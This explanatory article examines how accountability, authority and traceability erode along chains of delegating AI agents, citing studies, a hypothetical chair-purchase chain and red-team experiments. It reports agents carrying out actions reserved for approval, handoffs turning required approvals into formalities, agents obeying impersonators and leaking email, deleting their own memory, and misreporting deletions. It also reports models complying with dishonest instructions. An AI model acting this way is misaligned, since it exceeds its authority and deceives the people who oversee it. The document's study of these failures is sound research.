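# How accountability erodes when AI agents delegate to other AI agents

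## What does it mean for one AI agent to delegate to another?

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built around a large language model, that takes actions in pursuit of a goal, such as searching websites, sending messages, writing files or placing orders. Its principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and can change it or switch it off. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, describes an agent's work as a loop. The model plans a step, acts through the tools the surrounding software provides, observes the result and repeats. One action it can take is to give part of the job to another agent.

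One AI agent delegates to another when it hands over part of a task, and this can be mundane. For example, a developer asks an agent to write tests for a new feature. The agent reads a design document, writes the tests and passes the code to a separate agent that handles submissions to the company's shared repository. Ibrahim and Li (2026) use roughly this case in *Overlaying Governance* to point out that the actor changes, although everything still happens on the developer's behalf. Each handover is called a hop. A delegation chain is the series of hops from the person who made the original request, called the originating principal, to the agent that finally acts.

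*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that whoever delegates a task also assigns authority and responsibility for it, which raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome. According to the paper, most current agent software splits up tasks well enough for a prototype but neglects authority, responsibility and accountability.

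### Tools, sub-agents and other people's agents

An agent that queries a currency service for today's exchange rate is making a tool call. A tool is ordinary software that comes with a description, which the model reads to learn what the tool does and what input it expects. The tool's code determines in advance how it will handle a request. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, gives sending an email and querying a database as typical examples. Many developers now connect such tools through a common interface, the Model Context Protocol. Tomašev and colleagues reserve the word "delegation" for tasks too complex for a simple subroutine. That seems right, since the currency service makes no choices that anyone would later need to question.

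A sub-agent is any agent that received its task from another agent, and it does make choices. In the simplest case, the delegating agent starts the sub-agent itself, on its own operator's systems. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes an extreme version from Anthropic, in which a team of 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, had to write a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 59 intermediate statements to prove on the way. The lead had instructions to split the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers were told to expect work from the lead and to check with it if a task was unclear. The humans gave no other guidance on how to organise, and the team finished in 28.7 hours.

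That experiment matters for accountability because one operator controlled so much of it. Every helper ran in its own sealed environment without internet access, connected to the outside only through a gateway that Anthropic ran. A classifier checked each command and file edit before it took effect, and a second monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards. Anyone with questions about any of the thousand agents had a single organisation to ask.

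Some agent software cannot delegate in this way. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) surveyed 70 projects and classed 30.0% as single-agent only, while 18.6% had a coordinator in charge of specialised workers. In 12.9%, sub-agents could start their own sub-agents, potentially many levels deep.

The third possibility is to engage an agent that somebody else runs, perhaps through the Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents from different vendors find and message one another. To the delegating agent, this may look the same as a tool call, in which it sends a request and gets a response. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, and struggle when they have to deal with each other as long-lived peers with their own goals.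 But an agent that sees only the response has no direct way of knowing whether the other agent did the work or delegated it again.

These cases differ in how far the operator's control extends. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum governance that binds any two agents that meet. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent and can set the rules for all of them, as Anthropic did with its thousand agents. Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared setting, such as a marketplace, and accept common rules, but each can directly control only its own agents. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority, and the sensible default is to distrust unfamiliar agents. Tomašev and colleagues describe a similar range from the delegating agent's side. It can do the work itself, use a sub-agent whose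 capabilities it fully knows, go to an outside agent it has reason to trust, or try one it has never worked with. The expected cost and confidence differ for each option.

Most organisations were still near the bottom of that ladder in 2026. Reid and colleagues, who consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, found that deliberate multi-agent coordination was rare in the middle of the year, except in coding products that start worker agents. Only a minority of users even ran several agents side by side. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) found that 67.4% of organisational users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, never had two agents running at once during a week in June, compared with 10.7% of users inside OpenAI.

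### Authority, responsibility, accountability, liability and the power to halt

People use these words loosely. This does little harm with a single employee in a single firm, because the same few people tend to hold all five, but a delegation chain divides them among different parties.

Authority is what an agent is permitted to do, as distinct from what it is able to do. Responsibility is the duty to get a task done. Ibrahim and Li borrow their account of it from contract law, where a delegator passes a duty to a delegate, who must perform it for a third party, the obligee. Accountability means that an identifiable party can be made to explain an action and bear consequences for it. Legal liability is narrower than accountability. It is a duty, enforceable by a court, to compensate for harm or accept a penalty. The power to halt is the practical ability to stop the agent, with or without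 the right to do so.

Everyday English adds confusion by calling whoever caused an outcome "responsible" for it. Reid and colleagues use the word "attribution" for tracing an outcome to the agents and principals whose actions produced it. Accountability generally depends on this factual finding, since it is hard to make anyone explain an act that nobody can connect to them. But even if events are reconstructed perfectly, there may be no one who has to answer for them.

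Suppose a theatre uses an AI agent to sell tickets, and the manager has given it permission to charge a customer's card once for each booking. One night a fault leads it to charge 400 customers twice. The agent was responsible for taking payment and had the authority to make the first charge on each card. It had the ability to make the second charge but not the authority. The theatre company is liable for the refunds, which the agent cannot owe. The manager was asleep and charged nobody, but she is accountable because the board will want an explanation from her and may dismiss her if it is a bad one. The customers are unlikely to have a claim against her personally. She also had the authority to order the agent off, but she was in bed without her laptop and had no means of doing it. A night technician at the hosting company had the power to halt the agent by shutting down the server, which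 would have taken seconds. But he had no authority over ticket sales, had no duty to monitor them, and will not have to explain the failure.

An employee who double-charged 400 people could lose their job and reputation, but Reid and colleagues observe that dismissal and liability do not deter agents, whose identities are transient. They conclude that each agent needs an identifiable party who answers for its actions and for the limits on them. On that view, accountability always rests with a person or an organisation and never with an agent, however many agents stand in between.

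### Tokens, signatures and logs

Computer systems handle only part of this. They are fairly good at checking permission and recording events, and most proposals for keeping delegated work accountable build on the tools for those two jobs.

A service that receives a request has to establish who is asking (authentication) and whether that party may do this particular thing for this person at this moment (authorisation). South notes that when an agent makes the request, the service needs to identify both the software and the human behind it.

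The usual solution is an access token, a digital credential that a service accepts as proof that its holder may do certain things for a certain time. OAuth, the standard behind many of the screens that ask whether an app may see your calendar, works roughly like this. The user signs in at a separate authorisation server, reviews what the agent is requesting and approves it. The server then issues a token to the agent, which attaches it to each request. The service that holds the calendar checks the token before responding. The agent never needs the user's password. Ibrahim and Li summarise the token as a record of consent, scope and duration.

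The token's scope is the list of actions and resources it covers, such as reading calendar entries but not deleting them. It is normally a subset of what the user could do. When an agent passes on some of its authority, the scope may shrink but should never grow, a rule that security engineers call attenuation. The token stops working when it expires, or earlier if the issuer revokes it. South points out that a long task may outlive the token it started with. The agent then needs a way to renew its access, and the designer has to choose between interrupting the user again and letting the permission continue.

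Many access tokens are bearer credentials, meaning anyone who holds one can use it. If one agent gives its token to another, the service finds the token valid and grants the request, and nothing in the exchange shows that a different agent is using it. Stricter designs tie the token to a secret key and require the holder to prove possession of that key at every use, so a copied token can't be used without the key.

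Keys of this sort also make digital signatures possible. The signer has two mathematically linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. Software uses the private key and the exact text of a message to compute a short value, the signature. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against the text. If somebody changes "2,000 euros" to "20,000 euros", the check fails. A valid signature is therefore evidence that someone with the private key signed exactly this message. Authorisation servers often sign the tokens they issue, so that a service can recognise a genuine token without contacting the server.

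A log records what each account requested, when, and whether the system allowed it. Its value depends heavily on how accurately it identifies who made each request. South warns that services often cannot tell an agent's actions from the user's own, in which case the log lists the agent's actions under the user's name. The white paper recommends "on-behalf-of" credentials, which identify the agent and the user separately.

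Each operator usually keeps its own log and could edit or delete entries. One way to make changes detectable is to store with every entry a short digital fingerprint of the entry before it. An alteration then breaks the sequence from that point on, provided that someone outside holds a copy of the latest fingerprint. The provenance of a delegation chain is the record of who passed what to whom along the whole chain. Logs kept by separate companies form such a record only if somebody joins them, and Reid and colleagues observe that, depending on how the logging works, investigators may have to reconstruct the chain after the fact.

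### The chairs

A shop owner in Portugal asks an assistant, agent A, to buy chairs for at most 2,000 euros. A passes the search to B, a procurement agent that another company runs. B hires C, a data-collecting agent, from a marketplace abroad. C starts D on a rented server. D is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it without the developer's servers. While gathering information about chairs and their sellers, D copies a supplier's customer records.

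| Hop | From | To | Who runs the receiving agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shop owner | Assistant A | The owner's assistant provider |
| 2 | A | Procurement agent B | A second company |
| 3 | B | Data-collecting agent C | A seller on a marketplace abroad |
| 4 | C | D, an open-weight model | Open to dispute: C started it, on a rented server |

The chain includes different kinds of handover. Hops 2 and 3 each cross from one operator to another. In hop 4, an agent starts its own sub-agent, which looks safer, but no one has built anything like Anthropic's sealed environments and gateway around it.

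The owner mentioned only chairs and a price, so it is unclear who authorised the copying. South contrasts agents with older software, where clicking a button or completing a form gives a clear and auditable sign of what the user wants. An agent has to infer from ordinary language how much authority a person meant to give it. "Buy chairs for at most 2,000 euros" sets a budget but leaves open whose data a search may access. B may have used similarly ordinary language with C, and C with D.

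The supplier, and the customers whose details D now holds, could try to hold any of several parties responsible: the owner, the companies behind A and B, whoever offers C, the marketplace, or the firm that rents out the server. Each can say, with some truth, that it never asked for customer records.

And who can stop it? The owner can cancel the order with A, but does not know that D exists.

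## What is lost at each hop of a delegation chain?

Very little is lost between the shop owner and agent A. A's provider has her account details and her request in her own words, she can look up what A did, and she accepted the provider's terms when she signed up. None of this passes automatically to B, C or D. Each handover is a new message, usually with a new credential and sometimes with a new agreement, and the agents further down work without whatever the delegating agent left out.

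### Who is asking, and what for

The owner's identity tends to disappear early, for ordinary reasons. B can look for chairs without knowing the customer's name. A's provider may withhold the name for privacy, and the company behind B has a commercial reason to keep it from C's seller, who might otherwise approach the customer directly. When D finally requests data from the supplier, it presents whatever credential C gave it, or perhaps only the address of a rented server. The supplier's system may confirm that a credential is genuine without identifying whom D is acting for. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how context shrinks at each hop until the final action is authenticated but no longer linked to the original authorisation. It cites a survey in which 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human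 sponsor.

The purpose of the task changes more gradually, because a delegating agent often writes a new request instead of forwarding the old one. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) used questions about books to compare models that search the web themselves with models that hand the search to a second agent. The delegating models added more details that the user had not given. When forced to delegate, GPT-5 specified the medium of the work in up to 98% of its queries about books from before its knowledge cutoff. For newer books, only 4–6% of what it added about the medium was correct. The second agent could then correctly answer the question it received and still leave the user with a wrong answer. A single agent also makes wrong guesses, but they do less damage because it still has its earlier assumptions and search results.

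Something similar could have happened with the chairs. If A asked B for "chairs from reputable suppliers", B might have read "reputable" as an instruction to investigate the suppliers, and C might have taken the investigation as a reason to collect whatever D could reach.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for this drift. If each hop preserves the principal's intent with probability 1 − ε, the share lost after k hops is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. A loss of 3% per hop becomes about 14% after five hops and 26% after ten. The 3% is assumed, and the formula also assumes that losses are independent and that no agent repairs an earlier one. Intent may also not be measurable as a percentage. The owner's budget could survive all four hops while her unstated assumption that nobody would touch customer data was lost at the first.

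### Limits on authority

Limits are easier to lose than goals during delegation, because an agent can finish the job without them. In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave groups of agents 600 ordinary office tasks in which the user had reserved certain actions for explicit approval. In one task, the agents had to check pending vendor payments and prepare a batch, but issue nothing until the user approved. The tools for issuing payments were available throughout, and nobody was attacking the system. A single agent carried out reserved actions in at most 1% of tasks. Groups with one level of supervising agents did so in 2.7% of tasks, and groups with three levels did so in 19.8%.

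The deeper hierarchies also had more agents and more handoffs, so Xu and colleagues do not attribute the whole rise to depth. Not every kind of handoff has this effect, since networks of equal peers also pass work to one another and stayed below 1%, although they finished fewer tasks.

An agent can also mention a limit in a handoff but present it as less binding than it is. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, started from cases in which a reviewing agent had correctly found that another step had to come first, such as a security review before the company shared a file. A model then wrote a handoff, and another agent used it to choose an action without seeing the full policy. In the paper's opening example, the handoff describes the missing approval as a formality, and the last agent asks to send the file.

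Restrictions always survived when the handoff stated them directly. After several simulated rounds of compression, 97.2% of restrictions no longer worked as restrictions, and the last agent chose a forbidden action in 31.9% of cases. When handoffs left the problem for its owner to deal with, fewer restrictions stopped working (76.7%), but the last agent chose forbidden actions about twice as often (60.8%). These rates depend partly on the set-up, since the researchers had the last agent treat the handoff as authoritative and caveats alone as no obstacle.

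They then tried two repairs on a set of damaged handoffs. Restoring the full restriction, including who could lift it and what the agent could do in the meantime, cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. Telling the last agent to check for authorisation cut them to 1.6% but left the handoffs as damaged as before. Anyone who judged the chain by its final action would wrongly think the restriction had been passed on intact, and the next agent to receive the same text might not check.

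The receiving agent doesn't ask about an instruction that falls within its zone of indifference, a term from the study of organisations for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking them over. Tomašev and colleagues apply this idea to current AI agents, arguing that safety training and system instructions set the limits of the zone and that a model complies with anything that does not trigger a firm refusal. Each agent in a chain can then pass on a slightly worse version of the request, because no single version is bad enough to refuse. C would probably reject an order to steal customer records, but an order to build a full profile of chair suppliers falls well inside the zone.

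This argument rests on an analogy rather than an experiment, though it fits the case of the agent that read "formality" and continued well. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to challenge ambiguous requests or take them to a human. They also warn that people who receive too many such questions start approving requests without much thought.

### Sight and contract

If the owner became suspicious, she could see what A did, and A might get status reports from B. Tomašev and colleagues give several reasons why she may not be able to see what C did. A's agreement about monitoring is with B and does not cover C. The company behind B may not want to reveal its supplier to its client. The agents may use different monitoring protocols, and some links may involve private data. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) adds that the information connecting an event to its cause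 often breaks up as work passes through different frameworks, message queues and vendor-run systems.

A could rely on B's reports about C, and B on C's reports about D, but monitoring would then be delegated too, and it takes resources and gives agents more opportunities to cut corners. News of D would pass through C, B and A before reaching the owner, and C and B would each be reporting on a subcontractor they had chosen.

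The contracts also cover only one link at a time. A's provider deals with the company behind B, and that company deals with whoever sells C. If C's work causes a loss, Tomašev and colleagues envisage A's side claiming from B's, and B's side then claiming from C's. This fails at the first link where nobody agreed terms, or where the other party has vanished or cannot pay. C started D on a rented server, and nothing suggests that anyone agreed terms for what D would do. The supplier whose records D copied is in an even weaker position because it was not party to any of these agreements.

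### Two kinds of vacuum

A long delegation chain may lead to what Tomašev and colleagues call an "accountability vacuum", in which nobody answers for the outcome. Each hop puts more distance between the person whose intention started the work and the agent that finally acts, and it may be neither feasible nor reasonable to expect that person to audit an agent several hops away.

Distance alone does not create an accountability vacuum. The directors of a restaurant chain never see most of the meals, but the company still answers for them because it has taken on that responsibility. Tomašev and colleagues describe a well-run agent market in which every handover has a contract and nobody can escape responsibility by blaming a subcontractor. The danger lies in long chains without such commitments, so they propose points at which someone must either accept liability for everything downstream or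 go back to the principal.

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes a failure that can occur without a long delegation chain. It considers a software company where agents write code, automated tests check it and a person approves each change. In the paper's sense, a person or body is responsible for a decision only if the organisation recognises them as the one who decides and they have the time, attention and access to understand what they are deciding. A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision has taken effect and nobody meets both conditions.

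Suppose a reviewer needs 12 minutes to check a change properly, so she can check 5 an hour. If 4 changes arrive each hour, she can read everything. If the company adds agents and 40 arrive each hour, she has 90 seconds for each change and approves it because the automated tests passed. The log records the same approval in both cases. Romanchuk and Bondar call this ritual review. They argue that more automated tests make it worse, because a reviewer who is short of time relies on whatever is quickest to read.

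They offer no data and say the argument needs none. That is right for the main point, almost by definition, because a rate that can keep growing will eventually pass one that cannot. The claim about tests does need data, because it is a prediction about how reviewers behave. Even if it holds, the extra tests might prevent more harm than the lost attention causes, but the company would still have no one who could explain the decision. They suggest making someone answerable for a batch of decisions or for the whole system.

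Delegation probably causes the problem sooner, because an agent that is allowed to start other agents can multiply the decisions without anyone asking it to. D's copying fits their definition in a more extreme way than their own example does, because the reviewer had the authority to approve the code, while nobody in the chain had clear authority to copy the records.

### How much of the chain can an investigator recover?

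Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, define a measure of how often an investigator can trace an action to everyone behind it, called Attribution Completeness. Take each action that matters under the relevant rules. Its true chain runs from the agent that acted back to the originating principal. Now take the longest unbroken stretch, starting from the agent that acted, that the records allow someone to reconstruct. Attribution Completeness is the share of actions for which that stretch is the whole chain:

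Attribution Completeness = actions with a fully recovered chain ÷ all relevant actions

For the copied records, the full chain is D, C, B, A and the owner. If the record of the hop from A to B is missing, the investigator can trace the action only as far as B. The action then scores zero, even though three of the five parties are known. Under a companion measure, the average depth recovered, it would score three. The position of the gap matters a good deal. If the missing record is the one of C starting D, the trail ends at a rented server, and perfect records at A and B are of little use because the investigator has no reason to look there.

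Suppose, for illustration, that each hop keeps its record with probability 0.9, independently of the others. All four records then survive in 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of cases, though the investigator still identifies about 4.1 of the five parties on average. The 66% figure depends on the assumption of independence. It would be 90% if the four records always survived or failed together, and 60% if no two ever failed in the same case. In practice, missing records are likely to cluster by operator, because a company that does not log its handovers breaks every chain that runs through it.

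Nian and colleagues note that when several agents contribute to one result, an investigator has to recover a web of influences rather than a single chain.

### Dividing accountability into shares

If an investigator does find everyone, the next problem is how to divide accountability among them. Sun (2026), in *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, a theoretical paper by a single author at Jilin University, gives a numerical answer. Each handover has a delegation degree α between 0 and 1, the fraction of decision authority that the delegating agent gives away. An agent's accountability weight is the authority that reached it less the authority it passed on. For sub-agent j in a chain of k sub-agents, that is

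wⱼ = α₁ × α₂ × … × αⱼ × (1 − αⱼ₊₁)

The last sub-agent passes nothing on, so its weight is the product of all the degrees. For example, if A is the root of the chain and the handovers to B, C and D have degrees of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, D's weight is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36.

| Agent | Authority received | Degree passed on | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (root) | 1.00 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.18 |
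| C | 0.72 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| D | 0.36 | none | 0.36 |

The paper includes a proof that the weights sum to one, but the printed formula covers only the sub-agents. Their weights always sum to the first delegation degree, α₁, because the intermediate terms cancel. In this example, 0.18 + 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.90. The error is easy to fix by adding the share of the root, the party that started the chain, which is 1 − α₁, or 0.10 here.

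Sun also proves an upper limit on the weight of any single agent, 1 − (1 − m)ᵏ, where m is the largest degree in the chain. With these numbers the limit is 0.999 and the largest actual weight is 0.36, so the limit would be almost useless to an auditor. The paper describes planned experiments but reports no results.

The degrees of delegation are hard to interpret. In this framework, partial delegation means blending the sub-agent's action with a baseline action. That makes sense for an investment portfolio, one of the paper's three applications, because two allocations of money can be blended, but there is no halfway point between copying customer records and leaving them alone.

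The scheme also wrongly rewards agents for passing on all their authority, because doing so leaves them with no share of the responsibility. If A, B and C all did this, D would be responsible for everything. Tomašev and colleagues' rule that agents answer for everything they accept, even work they subcontract, seems much closer to what the supplier would want.

An agreed share does not by itself make anybody answerable. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, use a definition of accountability by the scholar Mark Bovens that requires a forum, such as a court or a regulator, to question the actor and judge the answers. They compare being accountable to such a forum with being a company director, a position that an institution must confer and that expertise alone does not bring. A weight of 0.36 does not confer any such position on D. Shares might still help operators who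 have already agreed to be answerable and only need to divide the cost, but then the weights should be assigned to the operators.

Nguyen and colleagues go further and argue that in some arrangements accountability is impossible however hard people try. In one case they examined, the AI agent was the only actor anyone could identify. But their claim applies only if the arrangement stays the same, and the marketplace could change it by requiring C's seller to name an operator for every agent that C starts.

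### Do software chains keep better records than people?

Human chains lose all of these things too, and arguably leave worse evidence. Someone who subcontracts a job by telephone may leave no record of what they said, while agents usually pass work on in text, which software can store in full. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, their tool that checks each action before it runs and keeps a signed, linked record of it, added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. A model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond.

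The records could also be very detailed. *SARC* (2026) proposes that every entry list the whole chain of principals and agents, which agent planned the action and which carried it out, the tool, the authority in force at the time and the rules the system checked. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* suggests grouping everything done under one delegation by a shared identifier, so that D's first contact with customer records would stand out without anyone reading its messages. Xu and colleagues, who had complete transcripts, could locate the handoff at which a limit was first lost, which few inquiries into human subcontractors could do.

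The objection is right that detailed records are possible, but they will exist only where someone has built the means to keep them. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, rated four kinds of automated decision system on whether they produce six kinds of evidence without extra logging. Rule-based software scored 0.83 and multi-agent systems scored 0.00, or 0.17 with half credit for partial evidence. The ratings are one author's judgement, and they don't show whether human chains do any better because they compare only software systems.

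Each operator logs only its own part of the chain. Aegis records which agent acted and in which session, but not the full chain above it. Xu and colleagues had complete transcripts because they ran all the agents themselves. Reid and colleagues call logs that nobody can join across companies a "broken attribution chain". They want every participant to sign its section of the log and a shared identity system to link the sections. Nian and colleagues say it is still an open research problem how several parties with partial records could reach a joint verdict.

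A detail that nobody recorded and that left no other trace cannot be reconstructed later, and signing a log does not prove that nobody altered it earlier. Nian and colleagues also report on a method that plants faint statistical signals in each agent's text, so that an investigator can later work out which agent wrote what. With all agent identifiers removed, it achieved 21.5–24.5% attribution, compared with 0–4.2% for other methods. But the signals must be planted when the text is generated, and whoever runs D has little reason to plant them.

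B's log could be complete, signed and accurate. It would show that B hired C, received a list of chairs and paid for it.

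## What have experiments and incidents shown about blame and traceability?

The company behind B can also use a log like B's as an excuse, since it shows that somebody else did the copying. Economists have tested how well such excuses work by letting the injured party in a laboratory experiment pay to punish whoever they blame.

### People punish whoever chose last

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in Zurich into groups of four, with 20 points for each group to divide. The first player could choose an equal split of 5 points each, or an unfair split of 9 points each for the first and second players and 1 point each for the two receivers. The first player could also hand the decision to the second, who then had to make it. Afterwards one receiver, picked at random, could show whom they blamed by giving up 1 point, worth 3 Swiss francs, to take up to 7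 points away from the other players.

Receivers took an average of 4.27 points from a first player who chose the unfair split directly. When the first player delegated and the second chose the unfair split, receivers took only 1.31 points from the first player and 3.96 from the second. Total punishment of the two players was about the same in both cases (5.02 and 5.27 points), so delegating shifted blame to the second player without reducing it overall. This happened even though the receivers knew exactly who had delegated and who had chosen, which most investigators of a delegation chain will not know.

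The first players seem to have anticipated this. Only 17% delegated when receivers could not punish, compared with 56% when they could. Delegating also had the highest expected payoff, at 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. In a ten-round version, delegation rose from 53% of decisions in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five, and receivers did not learn to punish it more.

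In another version, the first player could hand the decision to a computerised die that had a 40% chance of picking the unfair split. When it did, receivers took 2.98 points from the first player, compared with 4.64 when the first player had chosen the unfair split directly. They took little from the second player, who had played no part, and total punishment of the two fell by about a quarter, so some of the blame had disappeared. An AI agent resembles the second player in making choices and the die in having no points to lose. The experiment doesn't show whether people would treat it like the second player or like the die.

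Bartling and Fischbacher explain the pattern with a measure of responsibility. A player's share is the part of the total rise in the probability of the unfair outcome that the player's move caused. Let α be the fraction of first players who choose unfairly themselves, δ the fraction who delegate, and β the fraction of second players who then choose unfairly. Before anyone moves, the probability of an unfair outcome is α + δβ. Delegating changes it to β, and an unfair choice by the second player raises it to 1. If both moves raise the probability, the shares are

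first player's share = (β − α − δβ) ÷ (1 − α − δβ)

second player's share = (1 − β) ÷ (1 − α − δβ)

In the main experiment, the first player chose the unfair allocation 17% of the time and delegated the choice 56% of the time. Second players who were given the choice picked the unfair allocation 40% of the time. The probability of an unfair outcome was therefore about 39% at the start, 40% after the first player delegated, and 100% after the second player chose it. By Bartling and Fischbacher's measure, the first player had about 2% of the responsibility. The receivers, who had to guess these frequencies, gave the first player about a quarter of the punishment. Even so, Bartling and Fischbacher found that their measure predicted punishment better than measures based on unequal outcomes or unkind intentions.

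The measure avoids the fault in Sun's accountability weights, which let an agent escape responsibility by passing on all its authority. If a delegate is almost certain to misbehave, β is close to 1 and nearly all the responsibility stays with the delegator. A company that hired C knowing that C usually stole data would bear most of the responsibility for a theft.

In Coffman's *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (2011), the first player could either split 10 dollars with a poorer player or sell the right to do so to a go-between, who could not refuse. A fourth person could then punish only the first player. Keeping all 10 dollars directly drew an average punishment of 5.22 dollars. Selling the right for 10 dollars, which also left the poorer player with nothing, drew 4.30 dollars. This reduction was much smaller than in Zurich, perhaps because the punisher had nobody else to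 punish. Coffman found that even completely passive go-betweens lowered punishment.

The go-between may also be blamed for something it could not prevent. In Oexl (2013), *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, go-betweens could choose only between two unfair splits. First players were still punished less when they delegated the choice, and go-betweens were punished more than when the first player chose directly. Go-betweens did not receive this extra punishment when they could only start a random draw.

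Other experiments found no clear reduction in punishment, or found an increase. In a version Coffman tested where the go-between took money instead of keeping it, punishment fell only from $4.08 to $3.67, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame?*, a spokesperson announced the decision without making it. Where there was room to shift blame, receivers punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more for unfair splits, which Garofalo and Rott attribute to how the spokespersons delivered the news. Using a go-between therefore doesn't always reduce punishment for the person at the top. It seems to help most when the go-between makes a visible choice of its own, as agents B and C did.

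All these experiments involved small sums and a single go-between. In the Zurich game, the second player could not delegate again, so the results cannot show whether blame keeps decreasing over four delegations.

### Asking a machine to cheat

A person who expects less blame may also ask for worse things. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this in 13 studies with more than 8,000 people. In the main task, participants saw the result of a die roll and reported it, and higher numbers earned them more money. Some reported the number themselves and others had a machine do it. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary by the institute that led the research, gives these figures:

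| How the participant reported the roll | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By writing explicit rules for the machine | About 75% |
| By choosing the examples that trained it | About half |
| By setting a goal between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

Honesty fell as instructions became vaguer. Participants who moved the setting towards profit never had to ask for a lie. The shop owner's request for chairs also gave a goal, not a set of rules. Someone further up the chain who wanted customer data but didn't want to ask for it could get it by setting an ambitious goal and not checking closely how it was met.

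These differences do not prove that people behave worse with machines than with human helpers. When Köbis and colleagues had participants write instructions for both, participants did not always ask the machine to cheat more often. But the machines were clearly more likely to comply. In the die task, they followed fully dishonest instructions 93% of the time, compared with 42% for people. In a game about reporting income for tax, the figures were 61% and 26%.

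This could matter more in a chain, because a single refusal breaks it. Suppose a dishonest order has to pass through three delegates who decide independently at the rates from the die task. It would get through about 7% of the time with people (0.42³) and about 80% of the time with machines (0.93³). Real delegates would not decide independently, and the order would probably change along the way, as happened in the handoffs that turned a required approval into a formality.

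The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which were old by late 2026, so the 93% figure is a poor guide to current models. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on cheating, written into the user's own instructions. For this to work in a chain of agents, each agent would have to pass the ban on to the next.

### Agents that obeyed the wrong people

Those studies assume that a delegate knows whose instructions it is following. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents with email accounts, file storage and access to a chat server, and gave each an owner who could change its permissions. Four agents ran on Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K2.5, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them fail.

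The agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners, unless a request looked openly harmful. A researcher with no authority over one agent complained about missing emails, claimed to be short of time, and asked it for a list. The agent sent him the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and later the full text of nine.

Another researcher changed their display name on the chat service to match the name of an agent's owner. In the channel where they had been talking, the agent checked the account number behind the name, saw that it had not changed, and refused. The researcher then opened a private channel, where the agent had no record of that exchange. The service supplied the same account number there, but the agent accepted the name, deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and let the researcher reassign administrative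 access. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded.

Agents can also keep each other running. A researcher told two agents that belonged to someone else to respond to each other's messages with a thought and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. During that time, the agents designed a coordination protocol that nobody had asked for, and one scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely. Their owner had given no instruction to which any of this could be traced.

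Shapira and colleagues designed that test after an accident in which an owner blamed two agents for something a user was doing. The agents seemed to be stuck in a loop, and the owner panicked and shut one down. In fact, the user had been stepping in every few messages to keep them talking.

The agents' own accounts were also unreliable. One agent reported that it had deleted an email containing a secret, but its owner could still see the email in the mailbox. An unrelated agent then put the first agent on a public "arrests" list for deleting someone's password without authorisation, although that person had requested the deletion. In another case, an agent adopted a set of rules stored in a document that an outsider could edit. After the outsider changed the rules, the agent tried to make other agents shut down, removed people from the server and shared the document with another agent without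 being asked. A log of the agent's actions would show it following its rules, but investigators would need to question the outsider who edited them.

The study shows that these things can happen but gives no rates, which Shapira and colleagues say they did not set out to measure. The participants were trying to cause trouble, they did not document every failed attempt, and people started most of the agents' actions. Some agents also did well. One rejected more than 14 variations of a message with fake administrative commands. Another recognised that a researcher was manipulating a fellow agent, and the two worked out a safety policy together.

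### Can software name the culprit?

Automatic failure attribution uses an AI model to read the record of a failed multi-agent run and identify the agent and step at fault. The field's starting point was Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang, Yin and colleagues published in 2025, using failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method they tried named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%. Models have improved a great deal since, so these results don't indicate what is possible now.

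The benchmark's definition of fault would be a problem even for a perfect model. It assigns fault to the earliest error whose correction would have turned failure into success. Suppose A's careless request for "reputable" suppliers eventually led D to copy the customer records. Correcting that word might have prevented the copying, so A would be at fault. That answer helps an engineer repair the system, but the supplier is more likely to want to know who ran D and who let C start it.

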